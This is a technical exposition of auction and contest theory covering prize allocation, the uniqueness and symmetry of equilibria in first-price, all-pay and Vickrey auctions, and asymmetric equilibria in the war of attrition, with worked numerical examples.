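In 1902 the statistician Francis Galton asked how best to divide £100 between the first and second prizes in a competition. He proposed a ratio of three to one, but did not consider how the prizes would affect competitors' effort. Moldovanu and Sela (2001), in *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, answer the question for an organiser who wants as much effort as possible. They first solve for the contestants' shared strategy, then use it to compare prize schemes. If the cost of effort is linear or concave, the organiser should give the whole sum to the winner. If it is convex, so that each further unit of effort costs more than the last, several prizes may be better.

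Let the prizes be w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ wₙ ≥ 0. With costs linear in output and payoffs multiplied by ability, a contestant with ability v who produces output b and wins wⱼ receives vwⱼ − b. If output rises with ability, this contestant finishes in place j or better exactly when it is abler than the j-th best of its n − 1 rivals. Overtaking that rival increases its prize by wⱼ − wⱼ₊₁. Let fₙ₋₁,ⱼ be the probability density of the j-th best rival's ability. By the same argument as before, the slope of the output function β must equal the value of the extra prize money:

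β′(v) = v Σⱼ (wⱼ − wⱼ₊₁) fₙ₋₁,ⱼ(v).

A contestant with zero ability produces nothing, so integrating gives

β(v) = Σⱼ (wⱼ − wⱼ₊₁) ∫₀ᵛ y fₙ₋₁,ⱼ(y) dy, with j running from 1 to n − 1.

Moldovanu and Sela write the equilibrium as a sum over prizes, with the cost of effort as the type. In *Contest Design with Threshold Objectives*, Elkind, Ghosh and Goldberg (2021) use ability as the type instead and rewrite the sum in terms of the gaps between consecutive prizes. With a single prize of 1, only the first gap remains, and the formula reduces to the all-pay bid. Raising every prize by the same amount does not change output, because contestants receive the increase wherever they finish.

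Suppose three contestants have abilities uniform on [0,1]. For each contestant, the better rival's ability has density 2y and the weaker rival's has density 2(1 − y). A contestant with ability v produces 2v³/3 when there is a single prize of 1, and v²/2 − v³/3 when there are two prizes of 1/2. Splitting the prize raises output for contestants with abilities below 1/2 and lowers it for those above 1/2. At an ability of 0.30, for example, output doubles from 0.018 to 0.036, but at 0.80 it falls from 0.341 to 0.149. Expected total output falls from 1/2 to 1/4.

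A second prize encourages contestants who are unlikely to come first, but it also reduces strong contestants' incentive to win because they lose less by coming second. Moldovanu and Sela prove that when costs are linear, the lost effort outweighs the added effort for every distribution of abilities.

With nonlinear costs, the formula gives a contestant's cost instead of its output, so output is found by applying the inverse of the cost function. If cost is proportional to the square of output, for instance, output is proportional to the square root of the linear solution. The square root compresses the differences between strong and weak contestants, which makes a second prize more attractive to the organiser. In Moldovanu and Sela's example, three contestants have cost cx², where x is output and c is uniform on [1/2, 1], and the best split gives about 63% of the prize money to the winner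 and 37% to the runner-up. Yoon's *On the Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests* (2014) derives most of their results more simply by treating the contest as an all-pay auction.

### Checking the solution

The condition P′(v) = vG′(v) rules out gains from small changes in a bid, but a large change might still pay. To check, substitute P′(z) = zG′(z) into the derivative of the payoff from bidding as if one's value were z. The result is

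(v − z)G′(z),

which is positive when z is below v and negative when it is above. The payoff therefore rises until z reaches v and falls afterwards, so no deviation to another type's bid is profitable. Riley and Samuelson include this check in a footnote, and Moldovanu and Sela carry out a similar one for contests.

The same expression gives the loss from a wrong bid. With two uniform bidders, a bidder with value v who bids as if it were z earns (v − z)²/2 less on average. For example, a bidder with value 0.80 who bids as if it were 0.60 earns 0.02 less on average, whether the auction is first-price, second-price or all-pay.

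There may also be bids that no type makes in equilibrium. With two uniform bidders, these are the bids above 1/2, which gain nothing in either the all-pay or the first-price auction because a bid of 1/2 already wins for certain. The shared strategy is continuous, so there are no gaps to check between 0 and 1/2.

The derivation assumed that the strategy rises with value, so one must also check that the solution does. The slope of the all-pay bid is vG′(v), which is positive. The first-price bid is the average of the highest rival value, given that this value is below v. It rises with v because the average then includes higher values.

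The condition that the lowest type pays nothing depends on a minimum bid. Milgrom and Weber point out that a first-price auction has other symmetric equilibria if the seller accepts negative bids. With two uniform bidders, v/2 − k/v is an equilibrium strategy for any positive k. If k is 0.1, a bidder with value 0.20 bids −0.40, which means that the seller would pay it to take the item. Each bidder is better off by k on average, at the seller's expense. A minimum bid of zero eliminates these equilibria. (Ruling out equilibria in which the bidders use different strategies requires a separate proof.)

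### When values are related

If values are independent, a bidder learns nothing about its rivals from its own value, so its chance of winning depends only on its bid. Milgrom and Weber give an example with two bidders whose values are dependent. Both values are drawn from the same interval, which is [0,1] or [1,2] with equal probability, and they are independent and uniform within it. Each value alone is uniform on [0,2], so under the earlier formula a bidder would bid half its value. But a bidder with value 1.5 knows that its rival's value is at least 1, and in equilibrium it bids 1.25 instead of 0.75. The equilibrium bid jumps from 1/2 to 1 as the value passes 1.

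Milgrom and Weber's general solution applies when bidders' signals are affiliated, which roughly means that a high signal for one bidder makes high signals for the others more likely. The item's value to a bidder may also depend on the other bidders' signals. Let m(x, y) be the item's expected value to a bidder with signal x when the highest rival signal is y. In a second-price auction, the bidder bids m(x, x), the item's expected value if the strongest rival has the same signal. In a first-price auction, the bid b(x) satisfies b′(x) = [m(x, x) − b(x)]h(x), where h(x) is the density of the highest rival signal at x divided by the probability that this signal is below x, both conditional on the bidder's own signal being x. The solution is b(x) = ∫ₐˣ m(y, y) dL(y|x), where L(y|x) = exp(−∫ᵧˣ h(s) ds), so the bid is a weighted average of m(y, y) over signals up to x. With independent private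 values, m(y, y) is y and L(y|x) is G(y)/G(x), which gives the earlier formula.

Affiliation also breaks revenue equivalence. A second-price auction raises at least as much on average as a first-price auction. The price in a second-price auction depends on the runner-up's signal, which tends to be higher when the winner's is higher. The winner's expected payment therefore rises more steeply with its signal, so the winner keeps less of the gain. An ascending auction, in which the price rises until only one bidder remains, raises at least as much as a second-price auction because the remaining bidders learn from the prices at which others drop out.

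### When bidders dislike risk

A bidder in a first-price auction faces a trade-off between the chance of winning and the profit from a win. Let u(x) be its utility from a profit of x, with u(0) = 0. The equilibrium condition becomes

b′(v) = [G′(v)/G(v)] × u(v − b(v))/u′(v − b(v)).

For a risk-neutral bidder, the last ratio is the profit, v − b(v). For a risk-averse bidder, whose utility function is concave, the ratio is larger, so bids rise faster with value. Riley and Samuelson prove that greater risk aversion increases every bid above the minimum. The bidder accepts a smaller profit in return for a better chance of winning.

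In a first-price auction, two bidders with uniform values whose utility is the square root of profit bid 2v/3, the same as three risk-neutral bidders would. Expected revenue is 4/9, compared with 1/3 if the two bidders were risk-neutral. The second-price auction still raises 1/3, because bidding one's value is optimal regardless of risk attitude. Risk aversion therefore makes the first-price auction raise more revenue than the second-price auction. Affiliation has the opposite effect, and Milgrom and Weber conclude that there is no general ranking when both are present.

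### When types are discrete

The payment formula relies on comparing each type with types arbitrarily close to it. If only a few values are possible, these comparisons give bounds instead of an exact payment. In the earlier example, two bidders have values of 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the higher value wins and a fair lottery breaks ties, a bidder with value 1 wins with probability 3/4 and a bidder with value 0 wins with probability 1/4. If a bidder with value 0 pays nothing, Hartline's inequalities require only that the expected payment at value 1 be between 0 and 1/2. That payment is 1/4 in both the first-price and second-price auctions, but other rules with the same winners could produce a different one.

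Contestants with discrete types also have to randomise, for the same reason as bidders in a first-price auction. Baranski and Goel (2025) show in *The effect of competition in contests* that in the symmetric equilibrium each type randomises over its own interval of effort levels. The intervals are adjacent and ordered by ability, so a more able contestant always beats a less able one. The probabilities within each interval make the contestant indifferent between all its effort levels. In a two-bidder all-pay auction with ten equally likely values (0.1, 0.2, ..., 1), a bidder with value 0.80 chooses uniformly between 0.28 and 0.36, and one with value 0.90 between 0.36 and 0.45. With a hundred equally spaced values, the interval at 0.80 narrows to between 0.316 and 0.324, close to the bid of 0.32 that v²/2 gives for continuous values.

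## The proof that identical bidders must bid alike

The payment formula gave the bids that identical bidders submit if they share a strategy, but it did not show that they must share one. Maskin and Riley (2003), in *Uniqueness of equilibrium in sealed high-bid auctions*, point out that one of several identical buyers might plausibly gain a reputation for bidding aggressively. If its rivals expect high bids from it and compete less hard, bidding aggressively could be worthwhile. A war of attrition, where the last contestant to give up wins, has such equilibria, but a first-price auction does not if bidders draw their values independently from one continuous distribution.

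Chawla and Hartline proved this in 2013 by comparing what two identical bidders earn, and Hartline gives a short version of the argument in his textbook. He first shows that the bidders have only one strategy they could share, then that they cannot use different ones.

The first half of the proof is short. In equilibrium, a bidder with a higher value never has a smaller chance of winning, so the shared bid cannot fall as the value rises. It also cannot stay flat, because if every value between 0.5 and 0.6 led to a bid of 0.30, bidders would sometimes tie at 0.30, and any of them could win those ties by bidding slightly more. The shared bid therefore rises strictly with value, so the bidder with the highest value always wins and the payment formula determines every bid.

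### Two bidders and a random reserve price

Suppose that an auction with five identical bidders has an equilibrium in which two of them, Alice and Bob, use different strategies. The other three bidders matter to Alice and Bob only through the highest of their three bids, because each of the two wins by outbidding both the other and that bid. The highest bid therefore acts like a secret reserve price drawn at random from some distribution G. Whatever strategies the other three use, Alice and Bob would be in an asymmetric equilibrium of a two-bidder auction with this reserve, so it is enough to show that no such equilibrium exists.

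Let s₁(v) and s₂(v) be Alice's and Bob's bids at value v, and let x₁(v) and x₂(v) be their chances of winning with those bids. Assume for now that both strategies are continuous and strictly increasing, and that values start at 0. A bidder's expected utility u(v) has two expressions. One comes straight from the rules of a first-price auction:

u(v) = (v − s(v)) × x(v).

The other comes from the payment formula of the previous section:

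u(v) = ∫₀ᵛ x(z) dz.

The integral reflects how Alice's utility changes with her value. If her value rises by a cent and she leaves her bid alone, she gains an extra cent whenever she wins, so her utility rises with her value at a rate equal to her chance of winning. In equilibrium, both expressions must hold for both bidders.

Now take a value v at which Alice bids more than Bob. She also wins more often. Bob needs a value above v to match her bid, so she beats him with a probability greater than F(v). Alice reaches Bob's bid at a value below v, so he beats her with a probability smaller than F(v). Alice's higher bid is also at least as likely to clear the reserve. In symbols,

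x₁(v) = F(s₂⁻¹(s₁(v))) × G(s₁(v)) and x₂(v) = F(s₁⁻¹(s₂(v))) × G(s₂(v)),

and each factor is at least as large for Alice, with the first strictly larger. (Bids with no chance of clearing the reserve can differ, but they affect nobody's payoff.)

If the strategies differ anywhere, one bidder, say Alice, bids more than the other throughout some interval of values. We extend this interval as far as possible in both directions and call its ends c and d.

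Alice and Bob earn the same utility at the lower end, c. If their strategies meet there, they make the same bid and win equally often. Otherwise c is 0 and both earn nothing.

At the upper end, d, Bob earns at least as much as Alice. If the strategies meet at d, their utilities are again equal. If they do not, d is the highest possible value, and Alice's bid there beats every bid that Bob makes. If Bob copied that bid at d, he would beat every bid that Alice makes at lower values and clear the reserve just as often, so he would earn exactly what Alice earns. Since Bob could do this, his equilibrium bid must earn him at least as much.

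Bob's utility therefore rises by at least as much as Alice's between c and d. But Alice wins more often at every value in between, so the integral implies that her utility rises by strictly more. This is a contradiction, so the strategies cannot differ.

To see where the conflict arises, suppose values are uniform on [0,1], there is no reserve, and Alice bids 0.6 times her value while Bob bids half of his. At a value of 0.50, Alice wins with probability 0.60 and Bob with probability 0.42. If both were playing best replies, the integrals would give Alice a utility of 0.58 at a value of 1 and Bob 0.42. But at that value Alice bids 0.60 and wins for certain, so her utility is 0.40. Bob is playing a best reply, but Alice is not, because at a value of 1 she could bid 0.50, still win for certain and keep 0.50.

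The argument assumed continuous, strictly increasing strategies. Hartline leaves the general case as an exercise, but part of the assumption follows from known properties of equilibrium. Jin and Lu (2022), in *The Price of Stability for First Price Auction*, recall that with independent values, no single bid above the lowest winning bid occurs with positive probability, so a strategy cannot stay flat at any such bid over a range of values.

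### Where the premises enter

The proof uses the common distribution F when it concludes that the higher bidder wins more often. If Alice bids more than Bob would at the same value v, her chance of beating him is at least F(v), and his chance of beating her is at most F(v). If their values follow different distributions, no single F(v) separates the two chances. Jin and Lu reproduce an equilibrium found by William Vickrey in which Alice's value is uniform on [0,1] and Bob's on [0,2]. At a value of 0.50, Alice bids 0.263 and Bob bids 0.239, but Alice wins only 28% of the time, against 46% for Bob, because his values tend to be higher than hers.

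The proof uses the independence of bidders' values twice. Independence makes the reserve price equally favourable to Alice and Bob at every value they might have. It also justifies the integral, which requires that a bidder whose value rises by a cent can keep the same bid and have the same chance of winning. If values are correlated, a change in Alice's value also changes what she expects her rivals to bid, so the same bid may give her a different chance of winning.

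The tie-breaking rule matters because the proof requires equal bids to have equal chances of winning. Suppose a third bidder often bids exactly 0.30, and ties at 0.30 go to Alice but never to Bob. Alice and Bob could then make the same bid and have different chances of winning, and Bob would gain less by copying Alice. A tie-breaking rule that ignores bidders' names prevents this.

The remaining premise is that a bidder's payment depends only on its own bid and on whether it wins, so Alice and Bob earn the same at a value where they bid the same and win equally often. In a second-price auction, the winner's payment depends on the loser's strategy, so Alice and Bob can earn different profits from identical bids, and asymmetric equilibria exist.

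Chawla and Hartline stated their premises in general terms so that other authors could check them against new auctions. *Ads in Conversations* (2024) checks them for an advertising auction between two bidders. It lists three premises: a rank-based allocation, a bid-based payment and a strict preference for winning over tying. All three hold in its model when the discount rate is zero, and the only equilibrium is symmetric. For positive discount rates, it proves only that a pure-strategy equilibrium exists. But as the rate approaches zero, equilibrium bids converge to the symmetric ones, so any difference between the bidders' strategies must shrink to zero.

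One of Hartline's exercises shows that the preference for winning over tying matters. In this auction, everyone who ties for the highest bid receives the item and pays their bid. With two bidders whose values are uniformly distributed, bidding half one's value is still an equilibrium, but so is bidding zero at every value, because both bidders then get the item for free.

### All-pay auctions and rank-order contests

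In an all-pay auction, a bidder's utility is

u(v) = v × x(v) − s(v).

The proof needs no other change. The integral still holds because it does not depend on the payment rule. The higher bidder still wins more often because the highest bid still wins. Where the strategies meet, Alice and Bob pay the same amount and have the same chance of winning, so their utilities are equal. At the highest value, Bob can still copy Alice's bid and get her payoff, so the same contradiction follows.

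The proof takes slightly more work for a contest with several prizes. Alice may finish behind some of the other contestants and still win something, so they no longer act as a simple reserve price. Let A(b) be her expected prize if she produces output b and beats Bob, and let B(b) be her expected prize if she produces b and loses to him. Finishing ahead of Bob moves her up one place, so A(b) is at least as large as B(b). Neither falls as b increases, because producing more cannot worsen her place among the other contestants.

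If Alice produces more than Bob at the same ability, she is more likely to produce the larger amount and to place higher among the other contestants. Her expected prize is therefore higher, as long as a higher place sometimes brings a larger prize. The rest of the argument is the same, with the expected prize replacing the chance of winning.

*Mechanism Redesign* (2017) states the general result for position auctions, which assign slots of different worth in order of bids. Search engines sell advertising in roughly this way, with higher slots attracting more clicks. If bidders' values are drawn independently from one continuous distribution, a position auction has a unique equilibrium, which is symmetric and in which bidders with higher values bid more. This holds whether bidders always pay their bids or pay them only when served.

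A rank-order contest is an all-pay position auction in which the prizes are the slots and the contestants' abilities are their values. The output formula from the previous section therefore gives the only equilibrium, not just the only symmetric one. In the example with three contestants and two prizes of 1/2, there is no equilibrium in which one contestant works harder than the others would at the same ability. The conclusion also holds when cost is a nonlinear function of output, since we can treat each contestant's cost as its bid.

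### Identical bidders among others

The reduction to two bidders works even if the remaining bidders differ from Alice and Bob and from one another. Their values can come from any distributions and they can use any strategies, as long as their highest bid is independent of Alice's and Bob's values, and Alice and Bob face the same distribution G of that bid.

So the theorem also applies within groups. If values are independent and ties do not favour any member of a group over another, then in every equilibrium of the earlier auction, the ten large firms share a strategy, and so do the forty small ones. Nash's theorem guarantees only that a finite game has at least one equilibrium of this form.

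Jin and Lu use the within-group version to solve an auction that would otherwise have many unknown strategies. One bidder, H, has a value of 1 with high probability and 0 with small probability ε. At least eight other bidders, all called L, draw their values independently from a common distribution between 0 and about 0.73. Ties at a bid of zero go to H.

This tie-breaking rule depends on the bidders' identities, since it favours H, but it treats the L bidders alike, and ties at positive bids have probability zero. Jin and Lu conclude in Lemma 4.5 that all the L bidders use the same strategy, except possibly on a set of values with probability zero. This leaves two unknown strategies, one for H and one for the L bidders, however many L bidders take part.

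At most one bidder can bid zero when its value is positive, because if two did, either could gain by bidding slightly more. The L bidders share a strategy, so if one of them did this, all of them would, and therefore none does. They bid zero only when their values are zero, and all their values are zero with probability 4/e², or about 0.54.

This fixes how they bid. Jin and Lu show that H, when its value is 1, must randomise over a range of bids that starts at zero, so every bid in this range must earn it the same amount. A bid of zero earns 0.54, because H wins whenever all the L bidders bid zero. A bid of b must then win with probability 0.54/(1 − b). This reaches 1 at b = 0.46, which is the highest bid anybody makes. The value distribution of the L bidders then determines how H randomises, and the auction turns out to have exactly one equilibrium. (Jin and Lu need this uniqueness to measure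 how inefficient first-price auctions can be.)

Even when bidders within each group use the same strategy, there can be more than one equilibrium. The earlier version of this example, in which H's value is never 0, has several, some more efficient than the one above. Adding a small chance that H's value is 0 eliminates the other equilibria because it determines what happens at the lowest bids.

### When uniqueness comes first

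Symmetry also has a quick proof that does not compare bidders. Swapping two agents' names in an equilibrium of a symmetric game gives another equilibrium. If the game has only one equilibrium, the swap must leave it unchanged, so the two agents must use the same strategy.

The shortcut is useful in contests where the highest bid does not always win. In a Tullock contest, a contestant who spends x wins with probability xʳ divided by the sum of all contestants' spending amounts, each raised to the power r. If r is 1, the chance of winning equals the contestant's share of total spending, as in a raffle.

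The argument about Alice and Bob fails in such a contest. In an auction, Alice's chance of beating Bob depends only on the value at which he would match her bid, but in a raffle it depends on how many tickets he buys at each of his possible values. So Alice can buy more tickets than Bob at one value and still have a smaller chance of winning, if Bob buys many more than she does at other values.

Ewerhart and Quartieri (2019), in *Unique equilibrium in contests with incomplete information*, prove uniqueness directly for a broad class of these contests. Their model has finitely many states of the world and allows private information about the value of the prize, costs, budgets and the effectiveness of spending. Extra spending must have constant or decreasing effectiveness, and its marginal cost must not fall. The prize's value to each contestant must be the product of a component common to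 all contestants and one that depends only on the contestant's own identity and type. This covers independent values, correlated private values and a prize with the same unknown value for everyone. It excludes some cases in which one contestant's information affects what the prize is worth to another.

Suppose there were two different equilibria, joined by a straight line in the space of strategies. At each point on the line, add up the contestants' marginal gains from moving towards the second equilibrium. At the first equilibrium this sum cannot be positive, because nobody there can gain by changing their spending. At the second it cannot be negative, because then somebody could gain by moving back. The sum must therefore be at least as large at the second equilibrium as at the first. But Ewerhart and Quartieri show that it falls along the line, because each contestant's extra spending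 has diminishing returns and dilutes the effect of the others', so there cannot be two equilibria. The diminishing returns also give every type a single best level of spending, which rules out equilibria in mixed strategies.

None of these steps requires identical contestants. If the contestants are identical, the swapping argument shows that the equilibrium is symmetric. Ewerhart and Quartieri apply this to a model by Malueg and Yates in which two contestants each have a high or a low value for the prize, possibly correlated. Malueg and Yates had found a single symmetric equilibrium for every r up to 1, and Ewerhart and Quartieri's result rules out any asymmetric equilibrium, pure or mixed. For r below 1, one first redefines spending as xʳ, which turns the contest into a raffle with rising marginal costs. For r above 1, spending has increasing returns at first, and the theorem does not apply.

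A case with budgets is easy to solve. Two contestants compete in a raffle for a prize worth 80 to each of them, but each has money to spend only with probability 1/2, independently of the other. A contestant with money who spends x against a rival's y has a marginal gain of

(1/2) × 80y/(x + y)² − 1,

since spending beyond a token amount helps only if the rival has money too. Setting x = y gives spending of 10. Each contestant with money then wins 75% of the time and nets 50 on average. The theorem guarantees that there is no equilibrium in which one contestant spends more than the other.

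Symmetry helps with existence here too. In a related example by Ewerhart and Quartieri, only one contestant's low-value type has no budget. If high values are at least four times low values, there may be no pure-strategy equilibrium, because the other contestant sometimes wants to spend as little as possible but more than nothing. When both low-value types lack budgets, the contest is symmetric and an equilibrium exists.

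### Differential equations, risk aversion and correlation

Maskin and Riley took a different route to uniqueness in first-price auctions, and like Ewerhart and Quartieri they did not need identical bidders. Let φᵢ(b) be the value at which bidder i bids b, and let pᵢ(b) be the logarithm of the probability that bidder i bids less than b. For risk-neutral bidders, the best bid satisfies

Σⱼ≠ᵢ pⱼ′(b) = 1/(φᵢ(b) − b).

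The left side of the equation is the percentage increase in bidder i's chance of winning from a slightly higher bid, and the right side is the percentage loss in profit. There is one such equation for each bidder. At the highest bid, every bidder's probability of bidding less is 1, so once that bid is known, the standard theorem on differential equations gives a single solution.

It remains to show that only one highest bid is possible. Suppose there were two solutions with different highest bids. At the lower of these bids, the probabilities have reached 1 in one solution but not in the other. Maskin and Riley show that the gap between their logarithms widens as the bid falls. But the two solutions must agree at the lowest winning bid, which is a contradiction.

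This comparison is why the proof assumes that the lowest value has positive probability. Otherwise, the logarithms fall to minus infinity at the lowest value and can't be compared there. The assumption is mild in practice, because a reserve price even slightly above the lowest possible value excludes some bidders, and they supply the required probability.

With two bidders, Maskin and Riley also require that values be private, independent, and have an upper limit, and that a bidder with a higher value be more willing to pay for a better chance of winning. Risk-neutral and risk-averse bidders meet this last condition when their utility depends only on profit. With three or more bidders, the values must have the same upper limit, bidders with the same value must have the same preferences, and risk aversion must not increase with a bidder's value. These conditions prevent bidders from having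 different highest bids or skipping a range of bids.

Even then, only the bids that can win are unique. Maskin and Riley give an example in which one bidder's value is uniform on [0,1] and the other's on [3,4]. The stronger bidder always bids 1 and wins. The weaker one could bid its value or its value squared, and the outcome would be the same.

The comparison of Alice and Bob applies within a group whatever the other bidders are like, and it does not require the lowest value to have positive probability, but it assumes risk neutrality. Maskin and Riley's proof allows risk aversion and shows that even differing bidders have only one equilibrium, but it requires more conditions. Bernard Lebrun, who had earlier studied first-price auctions among any number of differing bidders, returned to the question of uniqueness in *Uniqueness of the equilibrium in first-price auctions* (2006).

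Maskin and Riley conjectured that without an upper limit on values, a symmetric auction would have a continuum of asymmetric equilibria. At first sight the utility comparison cannot rule these out, because it used the highest possible value, and now there isn't one. But a small change is enough in many cases. Suppose that Alice bids more than Bob at every value above c. Her lead in utility then grows with the value and never returns to zero. If Bob has value v and copies her bid, he beats her whenever her value is below v, which happens with probability F(v). Alice's own chance of beating him is at most 1. Her lead can therefore be no larger than

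v × (1 − F(v)).

If the average value is finite, this shrinks to zero as v grows, so a lead cannot keep growing. For identical, risk-neutral bidders with continuous, strictly increasing strategies, the conjecture can hold only if the average value is infinite.

Neither route covers correlated values. *Uniqueness in symmetric first-price auctions with affiliation* (McAdams, 2007) proves that Milgrom and Weber's general model with affiliated signals, with any number of symmetric, risk-averse bidders, has only one equilibrium in which every bidder uses a pure strategy that rises with its signal. By the swapping argument, that equilibrium is symmetric. Because the result covers only such strategies, it does not rule out asymmetric equilibria in which bidders randomise or sometimes bid less when their signals improve.

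### Bids on a grid and bidders that learn

All of these auction results assume that bidders can choose any amount, but actual bids come in whole cents or larger steps. A bidder then makes the same bid across a range of values, ties occur with positive probability, and Bob matches Alice's bid at more than one value, so the proof fails. Ahunbay and Bichler (2024), in *On the Uniqueness of Bayesian Coarse Correlated Equilibria*, note that a symmetric auction with discrete values and bids can have several equilibria.

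*Going... going... wrong* (2021) proves that a discrete all-pay auction with uniform values has exactly one symmetric equilibrium, but it proves no corresponding result about asymmetric equilibria. It cites computational experiments by Rasooly and Gavidia-Calderon, which suggest that any asymmetric equilibria of such auctions are close to the symmetric one.

Ahunbay and Bichler study bidders that learn, as many advertisers' bidding algorithms do by adjusting to past results. A "no-regret" algorithm earns, after enough rounds, nearly as high an average payoff as the best fixed strategy in hindsight. When every bidder uses one, their average behaviour approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. These are joint distributions over strategies in which no bidder would do better on average by committing in advance to one fixed alternative. Because the bidders' choices may be correlated,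 there can be many more of these than Bayes-Nash equilibria, so proving that there is only one Bayes-Nash equilibrium does not show that learning leads to it.

Ahunbay and Bichler find that in an all-pay auction with identical bidders, under mild conditions on the value distribution, the usual equilibrium is the only coarse correlated equilibrium among symmetric, differentiable strategies in which bids never fall as values rise. In a first-price auction, the result requires either that bids strictly increase with values or that the distribution function F is strictly concave, which means that low values are more common than high ones. Normal distributions, among others, violate the concavity condition.

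The difference comes from the temptation to pool at low bids. Suppose two bidders have F(v) = v², so that high values are more common. In equilibrium, a bidder with value 0.90 bids 0.60. Even if it won every time at that price, it would make 0.30. If both bidders always bid zero and split the wins, it would average 0.45. With the concave distribution F(v) = √v, the same bidder bids 0.30 in equilibrium. Winning every time at that price would make it 0.60, more than the 0.45 from pooling.

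Always bidding zero would not be an equilibrium, since a rival could win every round by bidding one cent. But a coarse correlated equilibrium requires only that no bidder can gain from a fixed deviation chosen in advance. Ahunbay and Bichler construct examples in which bidders with high values pool their bids in a correlated way and still meet this weaker condition. They conclude that no-regret learning alone cannot rule out collusion in first-price auctions.

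They also computed, for two bidders and grids of up to 21 points, the greatest distance between bids in a coarse correlated equilibrium and the usual bids. In all-pay auctions, this distance shrank roughly in proportion to the grid spacing for every distribution they tried. In first-price auctions, it did so only when F was concave.

These uniqueness theorems assume symmetric strategies, whereas Chawla and Hartline derived symmetry from the equilibrium conditions. Ahunbay and Bichler prove convergence for a learning procedure in which a bidder updates its strategy as if all its rivals had chosen the same one. Their results therefore do not rule out that identical algorithms, learning separately, end up with different strategies.

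## Games in which identical agents can play different strategies

The proof that Alice and Bob must bid alike in a first-price auction relies on Bob being able to copy Alice's highest bid and earn what she earned. Copying may not work in a second-price auction, because the winner pays the other bidder's bid. Suppose their values are uniform on [0,1], Alice always bids 1, and Bob always bids 0. Alice wins every time and pays nothing, so she has no reason to change. Bob could win only by bidding at least 1, and he would then pay Alice's bid of 1 for an item worth at most 1 to him, so he has no reason to change either. Hartline uses this example to show how bad an equilibrium of a second-price auction can be, since Alice gets the item even when she barely wants it.

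### When a rival's bid sets the price

In *All equilibria of the Vickrey auction* (2004), Blume and Heidhues found every equilibrium of the second-price (Vickrey) auction with independent private values and three or more bidders. *All Nash Equilibria of the Multi-Unit Vickrey Auction* (Blume, Heidhues and colleagues, 2006) extends the result to several identical items. With one item, each equilibrium has a threshold and one high bidder. Any bidder whose value is above the threshold bids that value. When their values are below it, the high bidder bids the threshold and the others bid 0. A threshold of 0 gives the usual equilibrium, in which everybody always bids their value. At the other extreme, one bidder always bids the highest possible value or more, and the rest always bid 0.

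Suppose three bidders have values drawn uniformly from [0,1], the threshold is 0.60, and Alice is the high bidder. If her value is 0.10 and her rivals' values are 0.50 and 0.30, she bids 0.60, they bid 0, and she gets the item for free. The rival with a value of 0.50 could win only by paying 0.60. Alice pays nothing whenever both rivals' values are below 0.60, which happens 36% of the time, and average revenue falls from 0.50 to 0.44. None of the bidders would want to change their bid even after seeing all the values.

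With three bidders there can be only one threshold, because any bid that one bidder sometimes makes is a price that another might have to pay. With two bidders, more equilibria are possible. For example, Alice could bid 0.4 and Bob 0.2 for values between 0.2 and 0.4, Alice could bid 0.6 and Bob 0.8 for values between 0.6 and 0.8, and both could bid honestly otherwise. If a third bidder joined with a value of 0.30, that bidder would want to bid between 0.2 and 0.4. Alice, bidding 0.4 at a value of 0.25, would then risk paying more than the item is worth to her.

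A small reserve price eliminates all the asymmetric equilibria when there are at least three bidders. With a reserve of 0.05, Alice no longer wants to bid 0.6 at a value of 0.01, because she would pay at least 0.05 if she won. She stays out at such values, which gives her rivals a chance to win, so they start to bid. Alice might now have to pay as much as they bid, so she has to stop overbidding at higher values too. Blume and colleagues call this process contagion, and it ends only when every bidder whose value exceeds the reserve bids that value.

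Asymmetric equilibria are harder to remove when the item is worth the same to everyone and each bidder has only part of the information about its value. Rasmusen (2006) illustrates this in *Auctions* with Paul Klemperer's wallet game. Alice and Bob each know how much money is in their own wallet. They bid for the contents of both, and the higher bidder pays the other's bid. In the symmetric equilibrium, each bids twice the amount in their own wallet.

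In another equilibrium, Alice bids ten times the contents of her wallet and Bob bids ten ninths of his. If the wallets hold 20 and 80, Alice bids 200, Bob bids 89, and Alice pays 89 for the 100 in the two wallets. Alice wins when Bob's wallet holds less than nine times as much as hers, and Bob wins when it holds more. Each wins exactly when the other's bid is less than the total, so neither can gain by bidding differently. Any pair of multiples x and x/(x − 1), with x above 1, also gives an equilibrium. If each wallet independently holds a uniformly distributed amount up to 100, Alice makes about 45 on average and Bob about 2, compared with 17 each in the symmetric equilibrium.

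Bob is cautious because he can beat Alice only when her wallet is nearly empty, and his caution makes it safe for her to bid aggressively. Maskin and Riley credit Paul Milgrom with noticing in 1981 that two-bidder ascending auctions of this kind always have a continuum of equilibria. Rasmusen points out that in a first-price auction, Alice would have to pay her own high bid even if Bob backed down. He adds that a sealed-bid second-price auction of a common-value item has only the symmetric equilibrium once there are three bidders. That claim must leave aside equilibria in which one bidder bids so much that the others give up. The problem returns in an ascending auction because the last two bidders know that everyone else has dropped out.

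### Waiting for the other side to give up

In a war of attrition between two contestants, each pays 1 per unit of time until one of them gives up. The winner's payment therefore depends on the loser's strategy, as in a second-price auction, but here the loser pays too.

John Riley found in 1980 that this game has infinitely many equilibria when values follow an exponential distribution. If the average value is 1, each positive number γ gives an equilibrium in which Alice will wait up to γv²/2 and Bob up to v²/(2γ), where v is the contestant's own value. When γ is 1, they use the same strategy. When γ is 4, Alice will wait up to 2 with a value of 1, and Bob up to 0.125 with the same value. Across all values, Alice wins 80% of the time in this equilibrium.

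To check the case γ = 4, suppose Alice has value v and consider the moment at which she concedes. A Bob who concedes at that moment has value 4v. Bob's waiting time at value w is w²/8, which rises by w/4 per unit of value, so the value at which he concedes rises by 4/w per unit of time. Under this exponential distribution, a Bob who is still waiting concedes at a rate of 4/w, which is 1/v when w = 4v. Multiplying this rate by Alice's prize, v, gives her an expected gain of 1 per unit of time, which equals the cost of waiting. She strictly prefers to wait at earlier moments and to concede at later ones. The same calculation works for Bob.

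In *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition*, Nalebuff and Riley (1985) proved that such a continuum exists for every smooth distribution of values between zero and a finite maximum. In *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information*, Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero (2026) show that the contestants differ in how quickly they concede for some distributions, and in how often they concede immediately for others. For example, if values start at 1 and exceed x with probability 1/x, there is an equilibrium in which Alice concedes immediately if her value is below 2, which happens half the time, and Bob never concedes if his is above 2.

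Amann and Leininger (1996) explain why the all-pay auction has only one equilibrium, while the similar war of attrition has a continuum of them. They study a family of contests in which the winner pays a weighted average of its own bid and the loser's. The all-pay auction puts all the weight on the winner's own bid, and the war of attrition puts it all on the loser's. If the winner's own bid has any weight, the equilibrium is unique, and with identical contestants it must be symmetric.

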